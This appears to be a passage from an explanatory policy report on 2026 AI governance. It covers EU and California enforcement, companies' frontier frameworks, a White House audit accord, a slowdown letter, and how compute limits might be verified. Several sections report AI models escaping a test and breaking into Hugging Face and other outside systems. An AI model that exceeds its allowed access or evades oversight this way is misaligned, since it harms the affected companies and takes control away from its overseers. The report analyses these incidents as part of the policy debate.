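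Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol but described the other as an internal prototype it never intended to release. The Commission could argue that an attack on a working company was no longer a laboratory test. Even if it won, a recall would take a product off the market but would not by itself stop a training run in California.

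The AI Office also has few people to use these powers. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit responsible. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and people who work with AI providers can report violations to the Office confidentially.

### One document for the law and another for the promises

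When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, it matters which document the company names as that framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its Preparedness Framework separate, to set out its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The legal document is less strict than the Preparedness Framework about stopping work. It allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, but omits the Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

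If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, California would therefore have a harder case than if the promise were in the legal document. The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53, which defines the term broadly to cover any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The state could also use the law's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages such risks. That ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

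Anthropic made the same separation in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The voluntary policy contained Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company withdrew two months later.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. If they could be fined for breaking any ambitious promise, their lawyers would advise them to promise less, and they would have to treat every experiment with a new safety measure as a permanent duty. The drawback is that the state can most easily enforce the least demanding promises. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing the subjects on which the legal document must contain a definite commitment, such as the conditions for halting development.

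### Testing and audits by agreement

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. A June 2026 executive order provides for government testing of frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

The government has nevertheless stopped releases by other means. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials had decided GPT-5.6 showed abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. She described the interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Developers could not look up in advance which abilities would lead to a suspension, and the public could not check whether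 officials treated companies alike.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways;
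- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will use.

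An audit of this kind could still catch failures that no capability test would reveal. For example, Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, and a competent auditor who checked every platform might have noticed. But confirming that controls work as the company intended does not establish that they are sufficient. The accord sets no capability level at which a company must add safeguards or stop.

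The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its text says laws might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

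### Federal bills and California's lawsuit

The main AI safety bill in Congress has stalled. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

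The draft would have given the federal government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model, which neither state law does, and a court hearing would have protected developers from arbitrary decisions. But it set a far higher standard of proof than companies have used themselves. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. A government lawyer with the same evidence could tell a judge only that the model might be dangerous, which would probably not establish an imminent catastrophe.

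On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case may test whether a developer is liable for weak safeguards even if it followed its own framework.

OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that it complied with SB 53, because that law leaves all other legal duties in place. The outcome may depend largely on what the company knew. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings can help show that harm was foreseeable. A ruling for California would make it legally riskier for companies to go ahead with weak protection, but it might also make them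 reluctant to put their concerns in writing.

### The request for a shared brake

None of these measures would slow all the leading developers at once. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that the US government support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They argued that society might need more time, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

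Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. A tally made soon after publication found 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%), with the percentages based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Senior researchers were overrepresented among the signatories. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

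The request was modest enough that people signed it despite disagreeing about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

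Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter played down the danger. He doubted that better security or oversight would do much to contain machines that improve themselves, and disliked that the letter opened by emphasizing AI's benefits. Others saw any such preparation as a step towards international tyranny. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was close to the strongest statement so many people would sign.

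Government help matters partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, a problem one signatory from OpenAI raised. A government could authorise such an agreement, apply it to companies that do not want to join, and negotiate with other countries.

### What verifying a joint slowdown would require

Each participant in a joint slowdown would want evidence that the others were complying. Experts quoted by Nolan compared checking compliance to nuclear arms control, in which countries accept limits and let others verify that they keep to them. Inspectors of AI development would have to agree with the developers beforehand on which work was forbidden, then find the computers and establish what they were doing.

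Large training runs need so many chips that they are hard to hide. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Each chip then completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply, would take:

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 29 days, and the site would draw more than 100 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than nine months at a much less conspicuous site. Yearly inspections could miss either run, so inspectors would need continuous records of chip use. They would also need sales records and power data, which might reveal undeclared sites.

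At a declared site, random checks could be quite effective. If a company secretly used 5% of its computing for forbidden training, and inspectors examined 60 randomly chosen machine-hours, the probability that every check missed it would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the company, assuming it could not falsify the records and they could recognise forbidden work.

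Recognising prohibited work may be the hardest part of enforcing an agreement. From outside, reinforcement learning can look like ordinary customer use, since the model is working on tasks in both cases. AI systems that do research may look like any other coding agents. Inspectors might need to see the code and the tasks, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Companies would want inspectors who could confirm that the work was permitted without passing those secrets to a competitor or another government.

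A limit on computing would also not stop researchers from finding better algorithms that get more from each chip, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable models. The agreement would need a procedure for lowering the limit and conditions for ending the slowdown. Without those conditions, participants could argue about when to resume, just as OpenAI and its critics argued about what counted as Critical.

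Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested starting domestically, with more disclosure about frontier training, internal use, the pace of progress and safeguards. This would give American officials practice in reading such records before they asked another country for the same kind, though it would not show them what China was doing.

### The case against thresholds in law

Legislators could try to avoid some of these difficulties by writing fixed capability thresholds into law, but these might soon be out of date, since the companies have repeatedly rewritten their own thresholds and legislatures move more slowly. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's computing threshold every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. A law could instead let a regulator set and revise the thresholds, or require developers to propose their own and defend their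 choices, as the EU does. Either way, the regulator would need enough specialists to argue with the companies.

The tests are also immature. A legal threshold tied to a particular score could penalise a harmless model, miss a dangerous one, and encourage developers to train for the test. This is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, but a weaker objection to rules that take effect when a developer cannot rule out a danger, or when a model has entered someone else's computers without permission. A court can more easily establish that a break-in happened than measure what a model might be able to do.

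Without written thresholds, governments also have to improvise. The American restrictions in summer 2026 affected some of the most capable models available, and the companies had no published standard to meet or contest. With even a rough threshold and a right of appeal, they would have known more about what officials expected.

Opponents of binding thresholds also point out that a national law does not bind competitors abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells a model there, wherever it is based, but not to a Chinese developer that serves only China. A recall cannot retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded. Even so, a national law would hold domestic competitors to the same rule, and much of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from each other. The risk of falling behind China depends on how long a legal slowdown lasts and how large the American lead is.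 A delay of a few weeks after a serious incident would risk far less than an open-ended halt.
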